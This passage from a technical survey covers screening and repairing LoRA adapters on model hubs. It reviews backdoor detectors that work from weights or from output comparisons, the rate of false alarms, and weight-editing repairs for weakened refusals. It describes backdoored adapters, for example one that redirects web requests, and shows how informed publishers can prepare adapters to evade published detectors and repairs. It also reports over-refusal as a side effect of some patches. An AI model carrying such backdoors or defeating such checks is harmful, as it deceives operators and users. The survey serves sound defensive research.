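Smaller changes are harder to interpret, since scores vary with the judge and the random seed. Some judges also fail badly on broken models. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested adapters that made a model repeat meaningless text. A small automated judge from Meta rated 99.4% of the answers as unsafe, while GPT-4o rated none of 300 as harmful. A tester should therefore read some of the answers before trusting a score.

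The volume of testing is a problem for a hub but less so for an operator. Running the 450 prompts of XSTest on 100,000 adapters would produce 45 million answers for a judge to score. An operator with a pool of 1,000 adapters would have 450,000 answers to score, and would need to repeat the test only when an adapter changed.

Models whose publishers openly removed refusals can often be identified by name. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reported in November 2026 that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face had "abliterated" in their names. An operator could exclude these with a text search. The paper points out that such a model could also contain a backdoor.

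Hidden behaviour is the hardest thing for a behavioural test to detect. In laboratory studies, researchers have planted it in adapters that still did their advertised task about as well as clean ones, so a good task score does not show that an adapter is safe. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), for example, backdoored adapters that sort malicious prompts from ordinary ones kept an accuracy of about 95%.

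Lelle also tested a detector that can be used without knowing the hidden condition. It adds phrases to the test prompts and records how much they change the adapter's answers. The detector separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the hidden condition. When none did, it still caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms.

The same detector also worked on a larger model and one from another family without new settings. But one of its two measures failed completely when the hidden condition was different. The main test included only 34 adapters, most of them backdoored, so the lack of false alarms is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a hub.

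### How weight inspection works

A backdoor is present in an adapter's weights even when no test prompt triggers it, so inspecting the weights might reveal backdoors that prompt testing misses. Inspection also takes little compute, because it does not require running the model.

For each matrix that the adapter corrects, the inspector first multiplies B by A to get the full weight change. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition then splits this change into separate patterns:

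BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

In each pattern, vⱼ is an input direction the adapter responds to, uⱼ is the direction in which it pushes the output, and the singular value σⱼ is the strength of the response.

The inspector next condenses the singular values into a few summary statistics. Two of them describe how far the strongest pattern dominates:

E = σ₁ / Σσⱼ

H = −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ / Σσⱼ

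E is the strongest pattern's share of the total strength. H is the entropy, which falls as the strength becomes more concentrated. A rank-4 adapter with singular values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 has an E of 0.80 and an H of 0.71. If all four values were 2.5, E would be 0.25 and H would be 1.39. A backdoor often links one simple condition to one simple response, so it may produce a more concentrated change than a broad task does.

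Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, combined E and H with three other statistics: the largest singular value, the total size of the change, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are extreme. They calculated all five for four matrices in one layer, which gave 20 numbers per adapter. They then trained a classifier on adapters that they knew to be clean or backdoored. Its formula is

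score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x holds the 20 scaled numbers, and the classifier learns w and b. It labels an adapter as backdoored if the adapter's score exceeds a chosen threshold.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), using models with two to three billion weights. All three classifiers were 100% accurate on adapters that were not in their training data.

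No single statistic was reliable across all three model families. Kurtosis was nearly enough on its own for Llama but much less informative for Qwen and Gemma. The total size of the weight change, which Aharon and colleagues used to find adapters that do nothing, was only slightly better than guessing for all three, so a check designed for that purpose would be of little use against backdoors.

The 100% accuracy applies to adapters that the researchers made themselves. For each family, they trained the classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on another 50 of each. The clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used for the clean training adapters, but from different portions. The backdoored test adapters had the same two kinds of hidden condition as those in training. This shows that the classifier can recognise new examples of familiar kinds of adapter.

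Fifty clean adapters are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 6% of clean adapters would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 50.

Sun and colleagues presented an earlier detector of this type, PEFTGuard, in 2025. It directly examines the changes to two kinds of weight matrix in every attention layer. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues instead use their 20 statistics, which make it easier to see what determines a score. Both methods must be trained on a large set of adapters already labelled clean or backdoored.

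### Weight patterns and harmful compliance

Paul studied whether an adapter's weights also show what its maker trained it to do. The study used 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten were normal adapters trained to imitate good answers. Another 14 were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers. Eight of these learned to favour harmful answers and six unhelpful ones. Paul built ten more by direct calculation, without training. The other four came from an earlier trial.

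Results are given as the AUC, the chance that a random unsafe adapter scores higher than a random safe one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Paul's classifier reached an AUC of 1.00 at separating normal adapters from the rest in a test of 11 adapters.

The classifier may have learned only to recognise the training method, because the normal adapters were trained with one method and the harmful ones with another. It also perfectly separated the harmful adapters from the unhelpful ones, and training method can't explain that result because both groups used DPO with the same settings. But that test had only five adapters, and the two groups were trained on different data, so the classifier could have picked up the subject of the data.

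The DPO-trained classifier failed completely on the adapters that Paul had built by calculation, rating every one of them as closer to normal than any DPO adapter (an AUC of 0.00). These adapters made the model repeat meaningless text, so nobody would want to use them, and the fault that broke them may also explain the classifier's failure. Still, the result gives no reason to trust a weight detector on training methods missing from its training data.

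Paul then tested the adapters on the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues had used. On average, the model complied with 11.2% of the instructions when using the normal adapters, 15.3% with the unhelpful ones and 26.6% with the harmful ones. Across these 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance, where 1 would mean that the two orderings were identical.

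The correlation comes mostly from the gap between normal and DPO adapters. The normal ones scored around 0.001 and nearly all the others around 0.999, so the score gives little idea of how harmful a particular adapter is.

Among the harmful adapters, ranking by the total size of the weight change gave almost the same order as ranking by harmful compliance, with a correlation of about 0.99. Both increased with the length of training. Size probably reflected how much harmful training an adapter had received, so it helps only if the inspector already knows that the training was harmful. A large weight change in an unknown adapter might just come from long training on harmless text, such as poetry.

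Paul made every unsafe adapter on purpose and expects unintended changes to be harder to detect. For accidental weakening, testing the model's answers is therefore still the only check supported by good evidence.

### Why laboratory accuracy may not carry over to a hub

A detector learns what is normal from the clean adapters in its training set. In lab experiments, these adapters usually share a base model, rank and training method. Adapters on a hub vary in all three, and even those Liu and colleagues collected for a single model differed widely in rank.

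Lelle found that one statistic, how much the size of the weight changes varies across an adapter's matrices, perfectly separated clean and backdoored adapters on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. On a version with 7 billion weights, its AUC fell to 0.65, and the random seed affected the weights more than the backdoor did. That test had only four clean adapters, so 0.65 is a rough figure, but the separation was clearly no longer perfect.

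On a small Llama model, the same statistic did little better than chance (AUC 0.56), while a different one worked perfectly on six adapters. Screening this way is useful only if the inspector already has labelled examples to show which statistic to use.

Even on the original model, a threshold chosen for rank-16 adapters caught none of the backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An inspector can read the rank from the settings file and choose another threshold, but a hub would then need labelled adapters for each common combination of base model and rank.

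Hubs also contain harmless adapters that resemble backdoored ones. A role-playing adapter may respond to a special phrase, and a company may want its adapter to replace one web address with another. The clean adapters in most detector studies do ordinary tasks, so those studies don't show how many harmless adapters like these a detector would flag.

Openly removed refusals are similarly hard to detect from the weights alone. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes an audit for abliterated models, but the audit's weight signal responds to any low-rank change. Every LoRA is a low-rank change, so that signal could not distinguish an uncensoring adapter from one that teaches cooking. The audit also runs the model, and detection in adapters would have to rely on that part.

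Finally, these detectors rely on the publisher not knowing about them. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues state this assumption, and Bulut did not test an informed attacker either. If a hub used a published detector, a dishonest publisher could run it before uploading and submit only adapters that passed. Laboratory accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to how well a detector would catch careless attackers, but not determined ones.

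### A language model as reviewer

In November 2026, Bulut tested whether a language model could find backdoors by reading a summary of the weight changes. A script produced a one-page list of the words that the changes affected most. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read this list, six example tasks and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. GPT-6 Astra had to decide whether the fine-tuned model did anything relevant to security that the description didn't cover.

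This approach avoids one weakness of the classifiers because the reviewer considers the adapter's purpose. For example, a changed web address is suspicious unless the customer asked for it.

Nearly all the fine-tunes, including every adapter, were made from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. The fine-tunes learned to write code that makes web requests. The main backdoor redirected those requests to a different address. Among full fine-tunes, the reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description allowed the redirection, it flagged only 1 of the 47. In a small repeat of the test on full fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B, which has about four times as many weights, it flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of 27 clean ones.

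The reviewer found none of the backdoored adapters from the weight summary. Bulut also gave the reviewer a different page, which compared the base model's outputs with and without the adapter.

| What the reviewer read | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the weights | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Comparison of outputs | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The weight summary failed partly because of its design. Half of it describes a part of the model's last layer that these adapters left unchanged, so that half was blank. The other half contained the new address for only 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters. A summary designed for adapters might do better, and Bulut does not claim that adapter weights are unreadable.

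For the output comparison, a script fed the six example tasks and their correct answers to the model with and without the adapter. At each point in an answer, it recorded which next words the adapter had made at least twice as likely. None of the tasks met the backdoor's hidden condition, but the backdoor was still visible because training had made the wrong address slightly more likely on ordinary tasks too. The address was still not likely enough for the model to write it, so a test that checks only finished answers would miss the backdoor.

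This is the most encouraging result so far for screening adapters, because the method doesn't require knowing the condition and runs each version of the model only six times. But the example tasks closely matched the backdoor, since all six involved web requests, and the reviewer's instructions included changes of destination as something to look for. A backdoor in an unrelated subject might not show up in these tasks.

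Results for other backdoors in full fine-tunes are another reason for caution. The reviewer, when reading the weights, flagged none of 12 models with a one-character change to the address and only 2 of 16 with harmful behaviours that a different language model had proposed. Bulut doesn't report how the output comparison did on these models.

How much the language-model reviewer adds over simpler tools depends on the task. A script that applied a fixed threshold to the output comparison flagged 25 of the 48 backdoored adapters and no clean ones. A hub could run such a script first and use the reviewer only for adapters that need closer reading, although the script would miss some backdoors that the reviewer catches.

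*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, from the security company CrowdStrike, describes a two-stage detector. The detector first works out which words an adapter's weight changes promote. It then runs the suspicious models and searches for a condition that would trigger a backdoor.

### False alarms among 100,000 adapters

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong about most of the adapters it flags, because backdoors are probably rare. Suppose that a hub has 100,000 adapters and 100 of them are backdoored. This number is only an assumption, since nobody knows the real one. If the output comparison did as well on the hub as in Bulut's test, the results would be

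- backdoored adapters flagged: 100 × 41/48 ≈ 85
- clean adapters flagged: 99,900 × 1/48 ≈ 2,080

Only 85 of about 2,165 flags would be right, or 4%. Another 15 backdoored adapters would pass.

The flags would still be useful for choosing which adapters to examine, because a flagged adapter would be about 39 times as likely to be backdoored as a randomly chosen one. But if a person needed half an hour to investigate each flag, the whole list would take more than 1,000 hours.

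The false-alarm rate in this example is very uncertain because it comes from one mistake in 48 clean adapters. A 95% confidence interval, a range of rates reasonably consistent with that result, is 0.05% to 11.1%. The table shows what this range would mean for the hub.

| False-alarm rate | Clean adapters flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 50 | 62% |
| 2.1%, as measured | about 2,080 | 4% |
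| 11.1% | about 11,060 | 0.8% |

The true rate may be towards the lower end. With full fine-tunes, the same comparison flagged only 1 of 240 ordinary clean models. At that rate, about 17% of flags would be correct. But all of Bulut's clean models came from one task generator, and a hub's adapters are much more varied. Determining the rate would require testing hundreds or thousands of public adapters.

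Repeating the same check would not remove many false alarms. Bulut had 31 of the weight summaries reviewed twice, and the two verdicts matched in every case. The mistakes seem to depend on the model under review rather than on chance, so a second check needs to be of a different kind.

The importance of false alarms also depends on who uses the detector. A person choosing between several similar adapters loses little by rejecting a flagged one. A hub that blocked every flagged adapter would remove the work of about 2,080 honest publishers to stop 85 backdoors. A detector could therefore be good enough for a cautious operator's pool but too unreliable for automatic removal from a hub.

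Flags from a test for weakened refusals would be right much more often if that problem is more common than backdoors. Suppose 10% of adapters weaken refusals and a test has the same error rates as above. It would correctly flag about 8,540 of the 100,000 adapters and wrongly flag about 1,875, so 82% of its flags would be right. The 10% is again only an illustration, but the result suggests that a hub would get more value from testing refusals than from searching for backdoors.

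### Undisclosed content in image adapters

A moderator screening an image adapter needs to know what it can draw. Hubs rely largely on the uploader's description, tags and sample pictures for this. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an uploader can fail to disclose that the adapter draws a real person, copyrighted material or sexual content.

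Some earlier methods check whether an adapter has learned a particular subject, but the moderator must already suspect that subject. Others look for any difference between pictures made with and without the adapter. These can mislead because an adapter also changes how the model draws related subjects. An adapter for one actor, for example, might alter other faces.

Qiu and colleagues developed a method that searches for the main subject without a list of suspects. It uses the same patterns as weight inspection. If z represents part of a prompt, the strength of the adapter's response to it is

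‖BAz‖² = Σ σⱼ²(vⱼ·z)²

An adapter responds strongly to prompts that lie along particular directions. A computer can calculate the strength of this response without generating any images, so it can test a very large number of prompts and shortlist those with the strongest response. LAG uses a similar measure to choose adapters for a language model.

The system then generates images for the shortlisted prompts, with and without the adapter. It searches for a prompt where the adapter's images are consistent with one another and clearly different from the unmodified model's. Those images should show what the uploader trained the adapter to make.

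The method is designed to find an adapter's main subject, not everything it can draw. A moderator also has to interpret the result. They can easily recognise a famous face, but they cannot tell from a picture of a private individual who the person is or whether that person agreed to the adapter.

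## Whether lost refusals can be restored after download

A person who finds that an adapter weakens refusals can reject it, but may have no substitute for what it does well. Further training on safety examples could repair it, but that takes computing power and suitable data, and Arazzi and colleagues warn that it can also erode the adapter's specialist knowledge. Mixing in the original training data could help protect that knowledge, but the downloader has only the finished file. Researchers have therefore looked for repairs that change the weights directly.

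### Removing part of an adapter's change

In *Safe LoRA* (2024), Hsu, Tsai and colleagues use two models that developers often publish together: a pre-trained checkpoint and the safety-tuned model built from it. For each layer, they subtract the checkpoint's weights from the tuned model's:

V = W_tuned − W_checkpoint

V records everything that changed in the later training, including the safety tuning. In the layers that need correction, Safe LoRA keeps only the part of the adapter's change, ΔW, that lies along the directions in V. The standard formula for this projection is

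ΔW_new = CΔW, where C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Suppose an adapter's change measures 3 units along a direction in V and 4 units perpendicular to it. The projection keeps the 3-unit part and drops the 4-unit part. The dropped part may have weakened refusals, but it may also contain what the adapter learned about medicine. Ponkshe and colleagues found that such directions carry both useful and harmful learning, which is a reason to expect some useful learning to be lost.

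Projection also can't supply refusals that neither the adapter nor its base model has.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the projection only to decide which layers to change. For each layer they calculate

ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

For the arrow above, ρ is 3/5, or 0.6. If ρ is below a threshold, they blend the layer with the same layer of a second adapter, which they have trained on safety examples:

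ΔW_new = αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

Layers above the threshold stay as they were. The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on the model.

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct on school mathematics, which raised its rate of harmful answers on one test from 11.3% to 28.3%. Safe LoRA reduced the rate to 15.1% and SafeMERGE reduced it to 8.8%. Both kept the model's accuracy in mathematics within half a point of 78.2%. When the researchers instead picked layers by how far the weights had moved, regardless of direction, accuracy fell to 42.1%, which suggests that large changes are not necessarily unsafe.

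SafeMERGE requires someone to train a safety adapter, which takes at most 2,500 public examples and can serve many tasks on the same model. But Djuhera and colleagues repaired only fine-tunes they had made themselves.

### Translating an unsafe adapter into a safe one

Arazzi and colleagues designed their method, NeWTral, for adapters that never learned to refuse. They trained a neural network on the pairs described earlier, each consisting of a subject adapter and a twin whose training data also included safety examples. The network learned to turn the subject adapter's weights into weights like the twin's. It can then convert adapters outside its training set, and the user needs no training data.

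NeWTral combines two such networks. One makes small corrections, which preserve the adapter's knowledge but leave more harmful answers. The other makes large corrections, which cost 23 points of accuracy on average, mainly because the model starts refusing ordinary questions. A small additional network, called a router, reads simple statistics about each matrix, such as the average and spread of its values. It then sets the share g of the stronger correction:

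W_new = (1 − g)W_small + gW_large

Repair lowered the average attack success rate across seven pre-trained checkpoints from about 70% to 13%. The rate after repair was about 7% for Llama-3.1-8B but more than 20% for both models with at least 70 billion weights.

Arazzi and colleagues also report that the repaired adapters kept 88% of their domain knowledge. This figure measures how closely the repaired model's answers resemble the original adapter's, not the share of facts kept. Accuracy on questions in the adapters' fields fell by 3.7 points on average, compared with 2.8 points for the twins.

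The method also transferred to new fields. When the researchers left a field out of the training pairs, the attack success rate for that field's adapters rose by 0.7 to 6.7 points, according to one judge.

Arazzi and colleagues then tested whether one fixed correction could repair every adapter. They calculated a correction for each field by subtracting the unsafe adapter's weight changes from its twin's. Corrections for different fields, such as medicine and law, were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. They conclude that no single direction in the weights can make every adapter safe.

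The corrections may be more similar than their cosine suggests, because two training runs differ partly by chance, and that would lower the cosine even if the parts that affect safety agreed. Repeating the training within one field would show how much of the difference is random.

In one late layer, the repair shifted the model's internal state along a single direction associated with refusing, and the shift was about six times as large for harmful prompts as for harmless ones.

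### NeWTral on adapters from Hugging Face

The researchers also tried NeWTral on 14 adapters that other people had published on Hugging Face, and 12 improved. Across 1,000 harmful prompts, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. This was a 29% reduction, compared with about 81% on the researchers' own adapters.

The share of harmful answers fell most for the risky financial advice adapter, from 63% to 16%, and in the worst case it rose by 6 points. Of the individual answers, 207 changed from harmful to safe and 61 from safe to harmful.

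Some of the shortfall occurs because NeWTral can translate only matrices with the same shapes as those in its training set, so an adapter must have rank 32 or be converted first. In the two adapters that got worse, NeWTral left many of the matrices untranslated.

Five of the 14 adapters were meant to remove refusals from safety-tuned models, but Arazzi and colleagues attached them to pre-trained checkpoints. One of these fell from 80% to 42%. The result shows that NeWTral can add some refusals to a pre-trained checkpoint with such an adapter, but not that it can restore refusals a safety-tuned model has lost. Repairing adapters for a safety-tuned model would require a translator trained for that model.

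### Amplifying the base model's refusal signal

The patch that Han and Takahashi tested in *Safety Direction Adapter* uses one recipe for every fine-tune in a model family. They run the safety-tuned original on harmful and harmless prompts and record its internal state at the end of each prompt. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average and scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction, v. The patch for a weight matrix W is

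ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

For an input x, the matrix W normally outputs Wx. The patch multiplies the part of that output along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. With λ = 0.2, a part of size 5 along v becomes 6.

The patch therefore amplifies a signal that the fine-tuned model still produces. This fits Guo and colleagues' theory that fine-tuned models still detect harmful requests but no longer refuse them.

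Han and Takahashi applied the patch to the public fine-tunes from their audit. The table shows the average change in percentage points for two versions of the patch. The mild version calculates a separate direction for each layer and uses λ = 0.2 on the small models and 0.4 on the large ones. The strong version uses a single direction for all layers, with λ = 1.

| Fine-tunes | Version | Compliance with harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests | General ability |
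|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mild | −8.5 | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Strong | −9.1 | +5.5 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mild | −3.5 | +1.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Strong | −12.2 | +21.8 | −12.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mild | −1.3 | +4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Mild | −5.6 | +7.6 | −2.5 |

The mild patch worked best on the small Llama models, which afterwards complied with 40.7% of harmful requests, compared with 44.2% for Meta's original. Their general ability score was unchanged, but this offers limited reassurance because the score was only 7.3 out of 100 before the patch and had little room to fall.

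With the strong patch, the small Qwen models refused about 95% of harmless test prompts. These prompts are deliberately worded to sound risky, so the models would refuse a smaller share of everyday requests, but they would still be frustrating to use.

Even with the mild patch, three of the eight small Llama models included in these averages did worse overall. The judges also agreed only weakly with each other, and relying on a single judge could turn the average safety gain on the small models into a loss.

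Some of the extra refusals may come from the harmless prompts used to calculate v. For two models that had responded badly, Han and Takahashi replaced those prompts with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Over-refusal, which had risen by 4.8 and 4.2 points, instead fell by 1.2 and 4.5 points. But one model's safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid over-refusal by amplifying the refusal direction only in the part of a matrix's output that is most active on harmful prompts. On published medical, legal and financial models, they report substantially better refusal of harmful requests and a negligible change in refusal of harmless ones.

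In a preliminary experiment without this restriction, patching a medical version of Llama 2 reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 31% to 4%. The unpatched model already refused all the harmful prompts under ordinary conditions, so the experiment is stronger evidence of improved resistance to attack than of restored refusals.

### Adding a reusable safety adapter

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, obtain their correction by training. They deliberately weaken a copy of a safety-tuned model, then train an adapter that makes the copy imitate the original. They keep the adapter's changes only in the layers that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. They can then attach this safety adapter to any fine-tune of the same model:

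ΔW_total = ΔW_task + αΔW_safe

For each fine-tune, they adjust one number α per layer, using a few safety examples.

Wang and colleagues tested SafeGene on five models and four tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. Fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 32.2% to 39.9%, and the safety adapter lowered it to 28.4%. Average accuracy on the tasks stayed at 90.1%. The final attack rate is below the original 32.2%, so the adapter must have added refusals as well as restoring them. Wang and colleagues didn't report over-refusal, and a model could refuse more harmless questions while still sorting news correctly.

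Adjusting α reduced the attack success rate by only about 1.4 points on one safety test with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with leaving every α at 1. A downloader who had the safety adapter but no safety examples would therefore lose little by skipping the adjustment.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, also add a reusable correction, but weaken it wherever it would interfere with the task:

W_new = W + αe⁻ˢΔW_safe

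The score s is higher in layers where the safety correction overlaps more with the task's own changes, and layers with higher scores get less of the correction. A layer with s = 0 gets all of it, and one with s = 2 gets about 14%. On a published medical model, one version of the method cut unsafe answers from 8.3% to 0.2% without reducing accuracy.

### Suppressing a backdoor without finding it

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defends against backdoored adapters by pushing the model's internal state towards refusal while it runs, without changing the adapter's weights. The direction of the push comes mainly from the trusted base model, so the method doesn't require knowing what triggers the backdoor.

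The researchers tested LoRA-Patch on adapters they had trained to solve mathematics problems and to comply with harmful requests under a hidden condition. Without a defence, the average attack success rates for three models were between 74% and 78%. Further fine-tuning on clean data barely changed these rates. LoRA-Patch lowered them to between 39% and 50%, but reduced mathematics accuracy by about two points. It was less effective on adapters for commonsense questions, where attack success rates remained between 42% and 71%.

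The push has to be applied to the right layers. Applying it to the last eight layers preserved accuracy, but applying it to every layer reduced accuracy in mathematics to zero. Huo and colleagues chose the layers and strength by measuring attacks on backdoored adapters they had built. A user who doesn't know the hidden condition can't repeat that check on a downloaded adapter.

LoRA-Patch is also aimed at backdoors that unlock harmful answers. Bulut's backdoor changed a web address and didn't depend on switching off a refusal, so pushing the model towards refusal probably wouldn't stop it.

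### What each repair needs and costs

| Method | What the user needs | Main cost or gap | Fine-tunes made by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | The safety-tuned model and its checkpoint | Can remove task knowledge | Full models, in Wu and colleagues' tests |
| SafeMERGE | The same two models and a safety adapter | Someone must train the safety adapter | None |
| NeWTral | A translator for the exact base model | 3.7 points of accuracy | 14 adapters |
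| Safety Direction Adapter | A patch for the model family | More refusals of harmless requests | Small models, mostly full fine-tunes, and six larger adapters |
| SafeGene | A safety adapter and, ideally, a few safety examples | Over-refusal not reported | None |
| EnchTable | The pre-trained model and a safety correction | Someone must train the correction | Full models |
| LoRA-Patch | Access to the model's internal state | About two points of accuracy | None |

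Most of these methods take the user little time once someone else has prepared the shared part. Han and Takahashi calculated the direction for a small model in one to two minutes. NeWTral took about nine and a half minutes to repair one adapter for Qwen2.5-7B, roughly half the time needed to train one with safety data. At that speed, repairing a pool of 1,000 adapters would take more than six days on one machine.

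Another option is to leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and check users' prompts. *HyperSafe* (2026) attaches a small network to the model to score each prompt for safety. This can't damage the adapter's knowledge, but the operator has to keep the extra network running.

### Why the results can't be ranked

Attack success rates after repair range from under 1% to more than 50%, but these figures come from different models, prompts and judges. Several groups have tested Safe LoRA against their own methods, and their results show how much these differences matter.

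| Test by | Fine-tuned for | Before Safe LoRA | After Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Programming | 80.2% | 4.8% |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Mathematics | 28.3% | 15.1% |
| Arazzi and colleagues | Eight professional fields | 71.4% | 53.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Four language tasks | 47.5% | 40.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | Mathematics | 47.1% | 57.6% |

Safe LoRA removed nearly all the unsafe answers in one test but increased them in another, where it also cut the model's mathematics accuracy from 59.7% to 3.0%. Djuhera and colleagues, however, had found almost no loss of accuracy on a different mathematics model.

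The Safe LoRA paper calculates V from a checkpoint and its safety-tuned version. Arazzi and colleagues instead supplied a safe adapter from the same field, and they applied the method to pre-trained checkpoints rather than safety-tuned models.

*CSULoRA* (2026) describes a method that weakens an adapter's changes just enough to bring them close to a safe reference, and reports a large fall in attack success. In Arazzi and colleagues' test, the method reduced the attack success rate only from 54.1% to 43.6%.

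The choice of judge can change the measured result more than the repair does. The fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B complied with about 43% of harmful prompts according to Wang and colleagues' main judge. A second judge scored a sample of 2,400 answers and rated only 80 as compliant, or about 3%. Compliance fell after the repair under both judges, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

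Comparisons on the same fine-tunes are more informative. On the eight small Llama models, Han and Takahashi's patch reduced harmful compliance by 8.5 points. RESTA, which adds the difference between a safety-tuned model and a deliberately unsafe copy, reduced it by 5.9 points and also slightly reduced over-refusal. SafetyLock, which steers the model as it runs, reduced harmful compliance by 5.8 points but raised over-refusal by 13.8 points. However, Han and Takahashi were testing their own method, and they had fixed the strength of the other two methods in advance.

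### Repair and publishers who intend harm

An openly uncensored adapter is a poor candidate for repair because its refusal rate may still be low afterward. The abliterated adapter that NeWTral improved most still gave harmful answers to 42% of prompts. An operator who wants refusals can leave such adapters out.

A dishonest publisher who knows which repair method people use is a much greater problem. When Arazzi and colleagues prepared an adapter to withstand NeWTral, the repaired model answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% without that preparation. Huo and colleagues similarly trained backdoored adapters to withstand LoRA-Patch, which lowered its average reduction in attack success from 56% to 22%.

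Han and Takahashi haven't tested their patch against attackers who adapt to it. They also warn that someone could misuse a published safety direction to weaken refusals, and they plan to release theirs in stages.

If an adapter's refusals were weakened by accident, a user can repair it and repeat the behavioural test to see whether the repair worked. Passing the same test is only weak evidence that a suspected backdoor is gone, so rejecting such an adapter is safer than trying to repair it.

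## What provenance records can and cannot establish

Provenance is information about an adapter's history: who made it, from which base model and data, and whether anyone has changed it since. With reliable provenance, an operator could refuse files from unknown sources and trace a bad adapter back to its maker. At present, most of this information comes from the uploader and nobody checks it.

### What a hub records now

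Uploaders to Hugging Face can use the "base_model" field to name the model they started from, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*. The site displays this name and lets visitors search for everything derived from a particular model. It also infers whether the upload is an adapter, a full fine-tune, a merge or a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save space. The model card can also list training datasets, intended uses and test results, but Hugging Face tells newcomers in its online course that cards are optional. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that no mechanism exists to verify the base model an uploader reports.

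Many uploaders don't name the parent model, meaning the one they fine-tuned. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes a map, the Model Atlas, of how public models descend from one another. More than 60% of that map is unknown, mainly because of these omissions. An earlier analysis of more than 800,000 models, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), found that at least 36% had no model card. About 60% had either no card or one with nothing useful about the model's origins. Many of the remaining cards named only the original ancestor, not the parent. After reading 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of these remaining cards named the true parent, so at most about one in five of all the models had a card that did.

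These figures cover models of every kind. Adapter records probably have fewer gaps, because the loading software reads the base model's name from the settings file. The name can still be wrong. Aharon and colleagues found a card that gave the wrong base model, contradicting the adapter's own settings file.

Hugging Face keeps a history of each repository and calculates a new revision hash from the contents after every change, so the hash doesn't depend on the uploader's honesty. An operator who requests a particular revision by its hash gets the same files each time, even if the uploader has since replaced them. The hash doesn't show who made the files or how they behave.

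### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its datasets and parent model, along with its licence and known risks. It extends the component lists that software companies use to find which of their products contain a faulty part. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for those lists, now have fields for AI.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much of an AI bill of materials Hugging Face's existing pages could supply. They ran a generator from OWASP, a software-security organisation, on each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads.

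| Information found | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The average completeness score of 54.31 out of 100 makes the records look better than they are, because 20 of the points reward required fields, such as a format name and a serial number, that every bill had. The category that includes datasets, limitations and risks averaged only 19.51%. The generator may have caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any model, although Hugging Face asks publishers to include one, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method could affect the results.

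The safety figure is close to the 11% that Han and Takahashi found when they read cards for small fine-tunes. Even where the field exists, it may contain a general warning but no test result.

Erfan and colleagues generated all of these bills themselves, so the study doesn't show how many publishers issue their own. They also describe AIBoMGen, a tool that creates and signs a bill, including hashes, during training. A record made at that point is harder to fake than a card someone writes at upload.

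### How signing works

A cryptographic signature lets a downloader check who published a model and whether anyone has altered it since. The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, released a standard format for this in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. For an adapter, the process would be as follows:

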